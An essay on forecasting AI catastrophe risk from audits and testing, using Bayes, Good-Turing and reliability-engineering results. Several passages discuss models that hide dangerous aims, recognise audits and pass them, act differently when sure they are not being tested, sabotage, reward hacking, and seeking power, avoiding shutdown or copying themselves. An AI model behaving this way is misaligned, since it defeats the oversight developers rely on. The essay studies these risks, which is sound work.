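Shimony advised against assigning a probability to the catch-all. Salmon calls one of the probabilities needed to update it "utterly intractable", because someone would have to predict the future of science to say what an unknown theory implies. In a 1962 discussion, reposted as *The "catch-all" factor*, the statistician G. A. Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses covers every possibility. He thought nobody could ever make such a list.

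Salmon proposes comparing two theories on the list. The catch-all affects both calculations equally, so it cancels out. A forecaster could use this method to conclude that sabotage is half as likely as reward hacking to cause a disaster. The method wouldn't give the total probability of a disaster, because that includes the catch-all.

Optimisation pressure is supposed to be evidence about what the catch-all contains. An optimising system selects actions that score highly, including ones its developers overlooked, whereas no similar process selects laws of nature that scientists have overlooked. This is a reason to give the catch-all a higher probability when the optimiser is stronger, and to expect its contents to be mostly bad. The argument doesn't determine how high the probability should be, because that depends on how many loopholes there are and how often they outscore honest work.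 The developers' search can provide some evidence about both.

### What does a clean search show?

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a system has a flaw that would lead to catastrophe. Let q be the probability that the search would find such a flaw if it existed. A search can come back clean because there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or because the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − q). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a clean search is

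p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If the probability of a catastrophic flaw is 30% before the search (p = 0.30), and the search has a 90% chance of finding such a flaw if it exists (q = 0.9), then finding nothing lowers the probability to 4%. If the search has only a 30% chance of finding it (q = 0.3), the probability falls to 23%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for this kind of flaw.

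Real searches probably find some kinds of flaw much more easily than others. Suppose half of the 30% comes from flaws that the search would find with probability 0.95, and the other half from flaws it can't find at all, such as behaviour that appears only when a model is certain it isn't in a test. A search that finds nothing would then leave an 18% chance of a flaw.

The table shows the effect of more search effort. Hits come at random, as in the toy model of two searches, so doubling the effort squares the chance of missing a flaw.

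| What the search can find | After one clean search | After twice the effort | After ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flaw, with probability 0.9 | 4.1% | 0.4% | practically 0% |
| Any flaw, with probability 0.3 | 23.1% | 17.4% | 1.2% |
| Half with probability 0.95, half never | 18.4% | 17.7% | 17.6% |

Doubling the effort barely changes the last row, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws that the search can't find. But if a different method had even a 50% chance of finding those flaws, a clean result from it would bring the 18% down to about 11%.

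The last row also describes a developer who isn't sure whether a method works. If there is a 50% chance that an audit can't detect hidden aims at all, running the same audit ten times won't settle the question. Tests with planted flaws give a rough estimate of q, though they may be a poor guide to natural flaws. AuditBench's success rates were 22% on the hardest group of models and 58% with the best tool. If those rates held for a catastrophic flaw, one clean audit would lower an estimate of 30% to between 15% and 25%.

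Forecasters who disagree about p can still agree on how much a clean search should lower the odds of a flaw. It multiplies those odds by 1 − q, whatever they were before. With q at 0.9, everyone should cut the odds to a tenth, so someone who started at 90% should move to 47%, and someone who started at 1% should move to 0.1%.

The formula assumes that a system without the flaw always passes. If it sometimes fails, a clean result can raise the probability of the flaw. Suppose auditors wrongly see signs of a dangerous aim in half of all safe models, while a model that has such an aim recognises the audit and passes 90% of the time. A clean result would then raise the probability of a dangerous aim from 30% to about 44%.

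### What if the search keeps finding things?

When developers find and fix a flaw, they have one fewer, but they also learn something about how many there are. Suppose a training process is equally likely to be careful, leaving two serious flaws on average, or careless, leaving 20. Before the search, the developers expect 11 flaws, and they have a 50% chance of finding each one. If they find and fix just one, the process was almost certainly careful, and they should expect about one to remain. If they find and fix eight, the process was almost certainly careless, and they should expect about ten to remain, nearly as many as they expected before the search.

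New kinds of failure also provide evidence about the catch-all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a newly discovered disease joins the list of possible causes of a patient's symptoms. The philosopher John Earman described this as shaving a new hypothesis off the catch-all. A forecaster might give listed failures a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the catch-all 5%. If an audit then finds a new kind of failure that she thinks had a 2% chance, she moves 2 percentage points from the catch-all to the list. If developers fix it completely, the total falls from 15% to 13%.

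She can't do this many times, because three discoveries of the same size would need more than the 5% she started with. Earman objected that shaving leaves less and less probability for later theories. But for a forecaster, running out is a useful sign that she set the catch-all too low and should raise it.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is a better measure of how much a search has left unseen. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If developers carry out 1,000 audit runs, each showing at most one type of failure, and 12 types appear exactly once, there is about a 1.2% chance that the next run will show a new type.

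The reason is that exactly 12 of the 1,000 runs showed a type of failure that none of the others did. The last run was no more likely than any other to be one of those 12, so its chance of showing something new was about 12 in 1,000, and the next run's chance is about the same.

Fixing the failures already seen doesn't lower the 1.2%, which is the combined chance of all the types of failure nobody has seen. If 8% of the runs showed a failure, perfect repairs might lower the failure rate to about 1.2%, but no further. A total count of failures can therefore mislead. One model might fail 200 times in 1,000 runs, always in the same five ways, while another fails only 15 times, but 12 of those failures are of types seen only once. The second model fails less often, but its developers have more reason to expect new types of failure.

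The estimate applies only to further runs in which the same auditor creates the same mix of scenes for the same model. If the auditor never gives the firm's system control of a website, no number of runs will show the system hiding the complaint form. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new type could be a harmless quirk or an attempt to escape.

The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate how many types of failure both have missed. Suppose each team finds 20 types. If 15 are the same, a standard method for counting wild animals gives a total of about 27 (20 × 20 / 15), of which the teams have found 25. If only two are the same, the estimate is 200, of which they have found 38. This method assumes that the teams search independently and that all types are equally easy to find. If both teams mostly find the easy ones, their findings will overlap more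 and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither team's methods can detect.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give test data for a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, probably because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data they cite on other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

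A repair can also create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a stage where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. To be confident in a fix, developers have to run the system for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure.

### How low a failure rate can testing show?

If a system fails at random in a fraction r of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is about e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n clean runs, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

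A thousand runs without a failure are therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A product that handles 100 million messages a day could still fail on almost 300,000 of them.

Littlewood and Strigini studied the same problem in civil aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That sounds extreme, but it would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They calculated what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of getting through another t hours is

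t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. For the same chance of getting through a billion hours, the tester would need a billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. A company that wanted to be 99% sure that 10,000 copies of an AI system would get through a year without a catastrophe would first have to watch those copies run for 99 years without one.

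Testers who start with a strong belief that the system is safe can reach a more confident conclusion, but most of their confidence then comes from that belief. A good track record might justify the belief. Under one simple assumption of prior ignorance, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Five generations of models without a catastrophe would give the sixth about an 86% chance of avoiding one. Many people would find that too pessimistic, but it also assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five, which is doubtful if it has new abilities.

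In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test set-up and the judge of its results were trustworthy. AI developers have the same problem, since they can simulate millions of conversations but can't be sure that the model treats them as real or that the grader detects every failure. If there is a 5% chance that the grader can't detect the failure that matters, even an unlimited number of clean runs would only reduce a 30% chance of a flaw to about 2%.

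Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit these calculations set depends on the system and the available evidence, and that readers wrongly credited them with a fixed one. Designers can also make a system depend less on its software being reliable. According to their 1993 paper, under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant having separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly limit what a model can damage.

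### Can developers forecast failures they haven't seen?

The rule of three treats every clean run alike, but some are much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures in a larger set of queries. For each query in a small test, the method estimates the probability that the model will respond with a particular bad behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would normally count as a pass, but here it counts as a 0.0001 probability of failure.

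Jones and colleagues then fit a trend to how this probability rises among the ten riskiest queries in the test, and extend it. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the trend is that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest one in 100 queries has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest one in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

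For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes in the main misuse experiment, 72% were. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

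They also tested behaviour closer to a system's own search. They gave a model a wide range of ordinary instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the predicted highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the model's answers may not reflect what it would do with real tools.

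This improves on counting failures because developers can get a warning before they have seen any. But the largest deployments in the study had only 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover users who adapt their attacks or put a model to new uses. The method can estimate the probability only of behaviours someone has already named, so it can't give a number for the catch-all.

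### Does the search restore the balance, or count for nothing?

The developers' search can reduce the share of surprises that are bad without making good and bad surprises equally likely again. Suppose a system's search could reach 100 unforeseen high-scoring states, of which 90 are bad and 10 are good. If developers find and remove 80% of the bad ones, 18 bad and 10 good states remain, so a surprise is still more likely to be bad. They would have to remove about 89% of the bad ones to make the numbers even. The 18 that remain are also unlikely to be a random sample of the bad states, because developers tend to miss failures that their tests can't trigger or their graders can't recognise.

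The system's safety depends on how likely it is to reach a catastrophic state. Equal numbers of pleasant and bad surprises wouldn't make it safe, because a pleasant surprise doesn't cancel out a catastrophe. A search that removed nearly all catastrophic states would greatly reduce the risk, even if most of the remaining surprises were mildly bad.

A clean search by the developers should still lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. It would leave the risk unchanged only if q were zero for every catastrophic flaw, as someone might argue if they expected a catastrophe to come from a failure nobody had imagined. That claim is much stronger than saying the developers' list is incomplete, and the record is against it. OpenAI's staff had seen most elements of the Hugging Face attack before it happened, though they failed to act on them. Automated searches have also found flaws that were on nobody's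 list, including the ring weakness in KataGo and GPT-Red's fake chain of thought. In the illustrative case where half the risk is impossible to find, a clean search still cuts the probability of a flaw by about two-fifths, from 30% to 18%.

Forecasters also need a starting estimate that evidence can change. In *Vindication*, Shimony defends the tempering condition, which requires scientists to give every seriously proposed hypothesis a high enough prior probability that evidence could lead them to accept it. In the formula for a clean search, a forecaster who starts at 0% or 100% will stay there whatever the result.

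Shimony also argues that scientists bring inquiry to a halt if they let the suspicion of some unspecified bias undermine every check of a hypothesis. Developers do the same if they dismiss every clean result because the search might have missed an unknown flaw. But science can usually recover when a check misses something, and developers may not be able to recover from a catastrophe. They can reasonably lower their estimate after a clean search and still decide that the remaining 18% is far too high to release the system.
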